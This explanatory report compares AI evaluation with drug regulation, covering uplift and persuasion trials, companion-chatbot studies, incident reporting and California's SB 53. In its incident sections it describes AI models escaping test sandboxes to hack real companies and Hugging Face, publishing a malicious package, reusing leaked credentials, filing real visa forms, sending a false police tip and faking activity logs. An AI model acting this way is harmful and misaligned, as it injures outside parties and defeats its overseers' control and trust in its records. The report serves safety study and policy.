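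The secondary results were more favourable to AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. That comparison is weaker evidence because participants chose whether to keep coming, and those who stayed in the AI group may have differed from those who stayed in the internet group.

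Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also combined all the tasks in one statistical model, which they chose after low completion rates weakened their planned analysis. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

How people used the models may partly explain the disappointing main result. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Participants who used the models more did no better in cell culture than those who used them less. The models were also often wrong on the cloning task, and a beginner may be unable to tell when a model is wrong.

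### What nine completions can rule out

Nine people completed the core tasks. If one more person had succeeded with AI and one fewer without it, the AI group would have been ahead.

The AI group's success rate in the trial was 0.79 times that of the internet group, but the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of novices can complete the tasks with the internet alone, the true figure with AI could be as low as 1.6% or as high as 17%. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not triple novices' chances, but it does not show whether they doubled them, halved them or had no effect.

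A larger trial could have detected a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%. For an 80% chance of doing so, researchers would have needed about 320 people per group, four times as many as took part, by a version of the formula used for rofecoxib. An easier set of tasks would also have helped, because researchers learn little from an outcome that almost nobody reaches. Hong's team had planned for a large effect on a fairly common outcome, but the outcome was rare and the trial did not find a large effect.

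Earlier laboratory trials were far smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one with eight participants and another with ten. Trials of that size can miss even a very large effect, yet developers sometimes treat the results as reassuring. In November 2026 the AI company Reflection compared its new model Beam with an existing one, Kimi K3, by asking novices to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges the small sample and an outlier, then concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". A small sample cannot support that conclusion, and a comparison between two models cannot by itself show how much either one helps novices beyond what a search engine already provides.

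Some researchers would abandon significance tests in uplift studies. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that these studies should describe in detail how AI changes people's behaviour, partly because nobody currently uses them to make a yes-or-no decision. That is reasonable for exploratory research, and the most informative parts of Hong's trial are arguably the descriptive ones. But an agency with the FDA's powers would have to make yes-or-no decisions, and it could not tell from a detailed description of ten people how often someone succeeds only because they used the model.

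Trials can also get more data by using an easier endpoint, such as answering questions on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The models included several that Hong's participants also used, so newer AI does not explain why the results differ. The tasks differed in many ways, but the most likely reason is that written answers do not test the manual skill and troubleshooting that laboratory work requires. A regulator who had seen only the computer-based trial would have expected far more uplift than Hong's team found.

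### Changing people's minds

Trials are much more informative when every participant contributes a measurement. In trials of political persuasion, for example, researchers can ask each participant how much they agree with a statement before and after they talk to a model.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran randomised trials to measure how well 19 models could persuade 76,977 adults in Britain on 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Averaged across the conditions tested, AI moved people's agreement by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. One month later, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

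With so many people, the researchers could also measure small effects. Giving the models personal information so they could tailor their arguments made them only 0.43 points more persuasive, though many commentators had feared that AI would persuade people this way. Telling a model to use plenty of facts and evidence increased its persuasiveness more, but also tended to make it less accurate. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and that 29.7% of its factual claims would be wrong, compared with 16.0% on average.

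A change of opinion is not a harm in itself, since a model may persuade someone of something true. It is only a surrogate for what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested the connection between opinion and action in two experiments that asked 14,779 people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with a persuasive model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

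But the models and instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between opinion change and signatures was almost zero (r = 0.05). In the second experiment, the fact-heavy approach was among the best of eight strategies at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures. A regulator who ranked models by how far they shift opinions could therefore restrict the wrong ones. Opinion change was still a less misleading surrogate than the suppression of irregular heartbeats in CAST, because AI on average moved both opinions and actions in the intended direction.

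These trials can also compare AI with skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against 56 elite debaters, among others, in experiments with 6,923 people. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

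The researchers then made the AI write as slowly and as briefly as a person, and its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. This test, which resembles a dose-reduction study of a drug, suggests that much of the advantage comes from the quantity of information the AI provides. Regulators could test limits on the AI's writing speed and length as a safeguard.

All these participants were paid to take part, so the trials measure how talking to a chatbot affects people who do it. They don't measure how many people would do it in ordinary life, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubted in 2025 whether people would choose to have long political arguments with a chatbot.

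### Loneliness and attachment

Many worry that people who choose to spend time with chatbots will become lonely or dependent. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI tested this in an early large trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

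On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the trial and socialised slightly less. The trial could not show that ChatGPT caused either change, because every group used it. The researchers acknowledge that a holiday or a change of season might have had the same effect.

The researchers also found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. This is a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice but let them choose how long to continue, and lonely people may use it more. After the researchers adjusted for time spent, voice users were a little less lonely than text users. That adjustment also weakens the comparison, because the voice chatbots led people to spend more time.

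In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came closer to a drug trial by randomising the dose. They altered a model's internal activity to create five versions, whose behaviour ranged from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one of them for five to ten minutes every weekday, and 89% completed the study.

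The warmer versions made people about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and keener to seek AI companionship in future. The effects were strongest at moderate warmth, and the warmest version put some people off. The researchers also calculated a "number needed to harm", a standard measure in medicine. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed a pattern of wanting the AI more while liking it less, an increase of about four percentage points. The pattern may be an early sign of dependence, but nobody diagnosed the participants with any condition.

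Kirk and colleagues found no significant difference in emotional or social health between the warm and cold versions. This null result is much more informative than Hong's because the confidence interval for emotional health ran only from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. A change of 0.05 standard deviations would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd, so the average effect on emotional health over four weeks was probably very small. The trial can't show whether a few vulnerable people were badly hurt.

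*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Some discussed personal problems every other day with an AI that agreed with them, others did so with a neutral AI, and a control group used no AI. Those with the agreeable AI ended up less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70, though they spent no less time with other people.

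How much AI companions seem to relieve loneliness depends heavily on what they are compared with. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), they relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did and about as well as talking to a human stranger. But in another study, daily texting with an AI companion helped less than daily texting with another person. A company and a critic could therefore give different impressions of AI companions by each truthfully reporting a different comparison.

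For people who already use AI, the most useful comparison may be with stopping. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Most of them used ChatGPT for practical tasks, not company. Those who stopped for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the others and met more people in person. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would normally have asked ChatGPT. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

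The trial is better evidence than a correlation, but it is not conclusive. Participants knew they had given up AI, which may have influenced their answers. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, although the results were similar after a statistical correction. The trial also excluded anyone who would not give up AI for $40 a week, and these people may depend on it most.

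*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, P below 0.005, for new claims about the effects of AI. Neither Zhao's main result (P = 0.028) nor Ibrahim's on social satisfaction (P = 0.022) would meet it. Drug regulators have traditionally guarded against false positives by asking for a second trial.

### Where the comparison breaks down

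A drug does not change while a trial is running. During Hong's trial, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, and the researchers gave both to the AI group, the second just four days before the end. Keeping to the original models would have produced a clearer result, but about products that were already out of date. The results came out six months after the last session. A regulator could not assume that they hold for current models, because METR's time horizons have grown so fast since then.

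Repeating the trial for each important model would help. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* describes possible remedies, including standard libraries of tasks that researchers can reuse. Reusing tasks would save months of design but would not shorten the time participants need to complete an eight-week task.

The control group changes too. Search engines now include AI answers, which Hong's team had to block. Zhao and colleagues point out that people who do not use AI are becoming scarce. Researchers can still take AI away from users temporarily, as Zhao's team did, but people who lose AI for two weeks after relying on it for years differ from people who never had it.

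Hong's trial tested novices, so its results are also a poor guide to how much AI would help skilled attackers. AI might help experts more, because they can spot its mistakes and ask better questions, or less, because they already know much of what it can offer. The trial was easier in some ways than a real attack, because participants had an equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the steps into one project. Even a perfect estimate of AI's effect on the average participant could miss the main danger. If only one person in 10,000 has the talent and persistence to succeed with AI's help, a trial of 153 people will almost certainly not include one.

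A different problem arises when one person's use of AI affects somebody else. Suppose that 200 people apply for 100 jobs, and researchers give half of them a model to improve their applications. If 60 people with the model and 40 without it get jobs, the trial shows a gain of 20 percentage points. But if all 200 get the model, there are still only 100 jobs, so the gain disappears. The trial correctly measured the advantage of having AI when others lack it, but not the effect of giving it to everyone.

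Harm can spread in the same way. If somebody in the AI group uses the model to defraud somebody in the control group, the loss is recorded in the control group and makes AI look safer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends randomising whole groups, such as schools or companies, so that either everyone in a group has the model or no one does. This works when the effects stay mostly inside the group. Fraud and computer attacks can reach anyone online, so any school or town used as a control could still be harmed by people using the model elsewhere.

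Researchers cannot run a randomised trial of a catastrophe. No ethics committee would let participants try to start a pandemic, and if a system escaped human control everywhere, there would be no unaffected population to serve as a control group. Researchers can only test parts of the path to a catastrophe, as Hong's team did with its separate tasks. They would then need another way to estimate how often people attempt the whole path and how often the remaining steps succeed.

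These obstacles matter much less for chatbots sold as companions. The main person at risk is the user, who can consent to a trial. The company can keep one version unchanged for a month, and psychologists already have questionnaires for loneliness and depression. Kirk's team showed that a trial of about 2,000 people can measure average effects on these outcomes precisely. A regulator could reasonably ask for such a trial, with an added group that uses no AI, before the product goes on sale.

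A regulator would still need evidence from after release. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) notes that most research on AI companions consists of one-off surveys, interviews and short experiments, which can miss how a relationship with a chatbot develops. The trials described here lasted from a few minutes to eight weeks, not counting brief follow-ups. Rofecoxib's effect on the heart became clear only in a trial that lasted three years.

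## Accidents, near misses and incident reports

Once a product is in general use, the first sign of harm is often a report about one person or one event. A doctor might report that a patient's liver failed a month after she started a new medicine, or a company might report that its AI model broke into somebody else's computers. These reports have no control group, so investigators have to judge from the details of the case whether the product caused the harm.

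### What one case can prove

Drug safety investigators ask much the same questions about every case. They check whether the harm began a plausible time after the patient took the drug, and whether it could have had another cause. They also ask whether the harm eased when the patient stopped taking the drug (dechallenge) and whether it returned when she resumed it (rechallenge).

In 1981 Naranjo and colleagues turned these questions into a scoring scale that hospitals still use. Suppose a patient gets a rash three days after starting an antibiotic. The case scores 2 points for the timing, 1 because the rash cleared up when she stopped taking the drug, 1 because other patients have had the same reaction, and 2 because nothing else is likely to explain it. The total of 6 makes the antibiotic a "probable" cause. If she also had a virus that can cause rashes, the case would lose 1 point instead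 of gaining 2, and the total of 3 would make the antibiotic only a "possible" cause. A rash that came back on a second course would add 2 points.

Rechallenge is strong evidence because it compares the same patient with and without the drug. But doctors rarely try it on purpose after a serious reaction, and they can't try it after a death. It would have been little use for rofecoxib, because a heart attack does not go away when someone stops taking a painkiller. Even a perfect case shows only that the drug can cause the harm, and finding out how often it does requires counting patients.

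Investigators of AI incidents have some advantages over doctors. A log can show exactly what a model did and in what order. Investigators can also restore the model to the moment before it did something harmful and let it continue a hundred times, perhaps with one detail changed. This works only if somebody kept the log and the exact version of the model. The websites and people that the model dealt with will have changed since, so investigators usually have to simulate them. Models also choose their words partly at random, so a single rerun proves little.

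### Four break-ins by Claude models

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said its models were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that the models were taking a test of hacking skills in a sealed environment. They got out through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers.

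Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. It described three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and found a fourth in August among transcripts the first search had missed. In each case, a Claude model was looking for a hidden flag on a simulated network. The model had been told it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open.

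Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, so in four runs it attacked a real company with the same name. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it about an hour later, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the target as real. In the fourth incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

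Anthropic first judged these incidents to be closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything was part of the exercise. That explanation can be tested, because if the false belief caused the attacks, evidence against it should have made the models less likely to attack.

In September Anthropic reported trying this with Mythos 5. Researchers restarted the model just before it committed to uploading the package, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside its test environment in about 45% of reruns, the same as before. It gave up its original route to PyPI only when given a line of text stating outright that the host was on the public internet,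 and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

Researchers also reminded the model which systems it was allowed to touch. It stopped immediately in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns after the reminder.

Anthropic therefore changed its diagnosis to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company said it had relied too heavily on the models' statements about what they believed. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task or tried to hide what they had done. It could not trace the biased reasoning to a single cause in training.

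The reruns also cast doubt on the most encouraging case, in which the research model stopped by itself. Anthropic had been cautiously optimistic about it in July. But when researchers reran the incident from earlier points, the model continued its attack most of the time, so the good ending may have been luck. Investigators could not have learned this from the original log alone.

Reruns are weaker evidence than a rechallenge in a patient, because the setting is artificial. The reruns began partway through an incident, so the model may partly have been continuing harmful behaviour already in its transcript. Anthropic also built a full re-creation of the Mythos 5 scenario, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after saying, correctly this time,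 that their environment was simulated.

The setup error was also a cause, and Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended. Similarly, if a pharmacist gives penicillin to the wrong customer and she has an allergic reaction, the mistake and the allergy were both necessary for it, and she will still be allergic after the pharmacy corrects its procedures. Anthropic also had a stake in what the investigation found about its own products, as a drug company would. It has agreed to let METR investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff.

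The four cases show that Claude models can break into real systems when they are told to hack and have no commercial safeguards, but they don't give a useful rate. Anthropic's first search found six such runs among 141,006, or about 4 in 100,000, though most of the 141,006 may never have come near a real target. It matters more how often models attack the real targets they encounter, and nobody counted those encounters.

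### A false tip in Philadelphia

In October Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions during tests. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August, none of which went any further.

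Another Claude model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised what they described as a roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting it.

Anthropic traced the tip to its own model, so investigators hardly need a causal scale for this case. The incident was hard to notice because police receive false tips from people all the time, and one more does not stand out as a baby with phocomelia did in 1961. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew that anything had happened, and a legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have shortened that part.

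Victims sometimes notice an attack before the AI developer does. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests. But neither of the two companies that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed Claude's attack.

### The deaths of young Character.AI users

The most serious harms people have blamed on chatbots are deaths, and their causes are much harder to establish. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations on Character.AI, which offers AI characters as companions. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, alleging that its chatbots had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship and that the service had not got him help when he wrote about suicide. Other families brought similar cases, including the parents of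 Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who died in 2023.

The children used the service before they died, which fits the families' account. It also fits the opposite explanation, that children who are already unhappy spend more time with a chatbot. Both could be true of the same child. Family, school and illness can also contribute to a suicide, and investigators cannot do a rechallenge, which means repeating the exposure to see whether the harm returns.

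A list of deaths among users cannot show whether a chatbot increases the risk of suicide. Roughly 10 in every 100,000 Americans aged 15 to 19 die by suicide each year. If a chatbot had a million users of that age with an average risk, about 100 of them would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect. To detect an increase, researchers would need to know how many teenagers used the chatbot and how their suicide rate compared with that of similar teenagers who did not.

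The transcripts are better evidence than the count. They can show whether a chatbot encouraged a child in danger or failed to direct him to help, and engineers could rerun the conversation to see how often the chatbot responds that way. But reruns can't show whether the child would have lived if the chatbot had answered differently.

The courts have not established what caused the deaths either. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's case go ahead, but at that stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others, so no jury decided the question. A regulator would not need such a verdict to require companion chatbots to respond properly when a user talks about suicide, because failing to do so is a dangerous defect whether or not it caused a particular death.

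### Why the FDA cannot get rates from its reports

The FDA collects reports of individual cases in a database long known as the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). Patients, doctors and pharmacists can report voluntarily. Manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive, within 15 days if the event is serious and not on the drug's label. Nobody has to show that the drug caused the event. This low threshold has produced tens of millions of reports, which the public can search with personal details removed.

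A report count is a poor guide to how often a harm occurs, because most cases never reach the database. In 2006 Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies that compared the number of adverse drug reactions reported with the number that occurred, and found that a typical reporting system missed 94% of them. The database also does not record how many people took each drug without trouble.

Suppose the FDA has 60 reports of liver failure in patients taking a new drug. If doctors report 6% of cases, there were 1,000 cases, but if they report 20%, there were 300. If the drug has between 100,000 and a million users, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 100 cases per 10,000 users. The rate is even harder to estimate after a reaction has been in the news, because doctors then report more cases. Some cases also enter the database twice because both the doctor and the company report them.

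Analysts partly get round these problems by comparing drugs with one another. They calculate a proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = (share of this drug's reports that mention the harm) / (share of all other drugs' reports that mention it)

If 4% of reports about the new drug mention liver failure, compared with 0.5% of reports about other drugs, the ratio is 8. Under a common rule, a ratio of at least 2, based on three or more cases, is a signal worth investigating if it also passes a statistical test. Regulators can calculate the ratio without knowing how many people take the drug. Under-reporting cancels out if doctors fail to report reactions to about the same extent for all drugs and all types of reaction, but they often don't. A signal justifies a proper study, such as a search of health records, but does not show that the drug causes the harm.

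Nobody can yet do the same for frontier models, because there are too few reports and no agreed list of reactions. The missing user count would be easier to fix, because a regulator could require companies that run models on their own servers to give the number of conversations with every report.

### What California asks developers to report

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, recommended a reporting system for adverse events. California then enacted SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Members of the public can also file reports confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

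| | FDA drug reports | SB 53 incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Manufacturers | Developers of frontier models |
| What they must report | Harm after use, whether or not the drug caused it | Four kinds of critical safety incident |
| Deadline | 15 days if serious and unexpected | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| What the public can see | Individual reports without personal details | A summary by the state, from 2027 |

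The main difference is in what companies have to report. Arnold and Llerena point out that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. These are the theft or alteration of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, a loss of control with the same result, and a catastrophe, which the law defines by dozens of deaths or a billion dollars of damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Under a similar rule for drugs, companies would report liver failures to the FDA but almost none of the Hy's Law cases that warn of them.

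Legislators deliberately narrowed the law with an amendment that limited some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm", according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The effect became clear at a hearing on 10 August 2026, when an official from the emergency office said that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The public learned about the attack because the two companies chose to disclose it. The office defends the outcome by saying that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is reasonable, but this incident involved models that escaped their developer's controls, which is close to the law's central concern.

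Singer, Ziosi and colleagues assessed the law for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in *Trust but Verify* (November 2026). They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in bad policies if they act early but leave people exposed if they wait. They say SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence, since it trusts companies to manage risks and gives the state ways to check. They call it a critical first step, but conclude that California still has to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. The Hugging Face attack supports that conclusion, because it was one of the most informative events of the law's first year and the reporting rule did not require a report on it.

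Even when a company has to report an incident, the state may not learn much. Arnold and Llerena say that existing state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, adds that these laws do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence the company has to keep. Without the logs and the right version of the model, nobody could repeat the reruns that overturned Anthropic's first diagnosis. Outsiders will see even less than the state, because the reports are exempt from public records requests (CalMatters, 2025).

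The law also misses people who build agents from freely available models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Matias and Zhang want an independent reporting system that covers these cases too.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Safety investigators value near misses because they are more common than accidents and show which safeguards keep failing. In October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary guidance that applies the idea to AI. According to Hoefer, the guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. A control near miss is an event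 that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The visa applications look like a control incident under the guidance, although they had no practical effect.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from an AI governance think tank, recommends making reports of near misses compulsory and including events during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the more serious events. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI let outside researchers in, but on terms that an air crash investigator would not accept from an airline. Mission Local reports that the company limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had detected irregularities weeks earlier. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

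Companies have a reason to say as little as possible, because an honest account of what failed and who knew about it can help someone suing them. GovAI suggests trying out legal protection for those who report early and candidly. American aviation has done something similar since the 1970s. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional mistake to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. The system receives many reports, but like those in the FDA's database, they can't show how often problems occur, because nobody knows how many go unreported.

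### Waiting for a disaster

The United States began requiring evidence that drugs were safe only after a drug had killed about a hundred people. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an early treatment for bacterial infections, as a liquid. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical related to antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but did not test whether it was poisonous, and no law required such a test.

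In October doctors in Tulsa reported several deaths to the American Medical Association, whose laboratory identified the solvent as the poison. Other patients had taken sulfanilamide tablets without dying in this way, so they served as a rough control group. Of 353 people known to have taken the liquid, 105 died, 34 of them children. The FDA could seize the product only because the company had labelled it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Inspectors tracked down nearly all of the 240 gallons the company had made.

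A stronger drug law had been stuck in Congress since 1933. President Roosevelt signed one in June 1938, about eight months after the first reports of deaths. The disaster made it hard for opponents to deny that the existing law was inadequate.

After the Hugging Face attack, Fortune (2026) reported that some AI security experts expected their field to need the same kind of shock, a "Three Mile Island for AI". California's recent history partly supports their view. In 2024 eight members of Congress from the state dismissed the dangers behind a tougher bill, SB 1047, as "hypothetical", and Governor Newsom vetoed it. After the break-ins of 2026, his office published *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which proposes wider incident reporting and letting the state order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. OpenAI, which had opposed SB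 1047, asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Nobody had died in the break-ins, so politicians seem able to respond to events much less serious than a disaster.

There is also a practical case for waiting until after an accident to write a law. Lawmakers can then address something that actually happened, without the risk of burdening companies with rules against dangers that never appear. This is half of the dilemma described in the Carnegie report. But the lessons lawmakers draw from disasters are narrow. The 1938 law dealt with poisonous medicines, and Congress did not require proof that drugs worked until after thalidomide.

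The stronger objection is that the worst AI harms might leave no chance to learn from them. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who wrote the state's AI safety law, told Mission Local that Newsom's veto was a mistake, because national security depends on planning for an attack before it happens. The sulfanilamide poisonings stopped once inspectors collected the bottles, but nobody can collect every copy of a model that people have downloaded. An engineered pandemic would also keep spreading after investigators identified its source.

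An AI disaster might also leave poor evidence. The sulfanilamide investigators could analyse what was left in the bottle. Mission Local reports that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own activity logs before they broke into Hugging Face. Outside researchers could still establish much of what had happened, but they might not be able to if a more capable system were trying to mislead them.

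## Gradual harms measured across populations

People can report a harm only if they notice it and connect it with AI. Some harms may build up too gradually for that. Chatbots might make some users more depressed, for example, or doctors might lose skills they no longer practise. Researchers have to compare large groups of people to find such harms.

### Why nobody would notice

Suppose that 10% of adults become depressed each year, and that using a chatbot raises the figure to 10.5%. Among 100 million users, the chatbot would cause 500,000 extra cases a year. A doctor whose 1,000 patients all used it would expect 105 cases instead of 100. But chance alone would typically move her count by about ten, so five extra cases would not stand out. Her patients could not tell whether the chatbot had caused their depression either, because 100 of every 105 cases would have occurred without it, and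 no examination could identify the other five.

Rofecoxib nearly doubled the rate of clotting events, and a trial with about 1,300 patients per group could detect that. A trial would have to follow about 58,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the rate of a harm from 10% to 10.5%. The largest trial of chatbots and loneliness had about 2,000 participants.

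Health records cover enough people, but researchers would struggle to find a comparison group. People who avoid chatbots may differ from users in age, work and much else. AI can also affect people who don't use it, since a graduate who has never used it may still lose a job to it. Depression also has many causes, so if diagnoses rose after chatbots spread, the reason might be the chatbots, a recession, or doctors diagnosing it more readily.

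### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the company's estimates of how many users show signs of serious distress in a given week. Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. Together, these figures imply very large numbers of people:

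| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number among 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong in more than one row. OpenAI also warns that its system flags some conversations wrongly, which can greatly inflate the count when the condition is rare. Suppose that 500 in every million users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the system catches 400 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, or about 300 people, the company would report 700 per million, or 0.07%. More than four in ten of those would be false alarms.

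Even a perfect count would not show whether ChatGPT had harmed anyone, because OpenAI gave no background rate. The 0.15% of users with signs of suicidal planning could be any mix of people the chatbot made worse, people who turned to it because they were already in crisis, and people it persuaded to get help.

Surveys offer only a rough comparison. In American government surveys, about 1.5% of adults say they made a suicide plan in the past year. If each was at risk for one week, about 0.03% of adults would be at risk in any given week, and OpenAI's figure would look alarmingly high. If each was at risk for five weeks, the weekly share would be about 0.14%, almost the same as OpenAI's. The comparison is also rough because ChatGPT's users live in many countries and not everyone with a plan tells a chatbot about it.

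OpenAI has better evidence about its model's answers than about its users' health. It tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. According to its automated grader, the model behaved as intended 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. This is a large improvement in a surrogate endpoint, but the company did not report whether users became any safer. The clinicians who graded some of the answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so experts do not fully agree on what a good answer is.

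### Conversations in which users hand over their judgement

Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and two other institutions (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) looked for a subtler harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They wanted to know how often a conversation might lead users to believe something false, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. In one pattern, users asked for word-for-word messages to send to a romantic interest, sent them almost unchanged and came back for the next instruction.

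To protect privacy, the researchers used Claude models to read the conversations. A small model removed those irrelevant to the question, such as requests for help with code, and a larger one scored the rest from "none" to "severe". It rated about 1 in 1,300 conversations as having severe potential for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for borrowed moral judgements, and 1 in 6,000 for actions against the user's values. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for false beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms.

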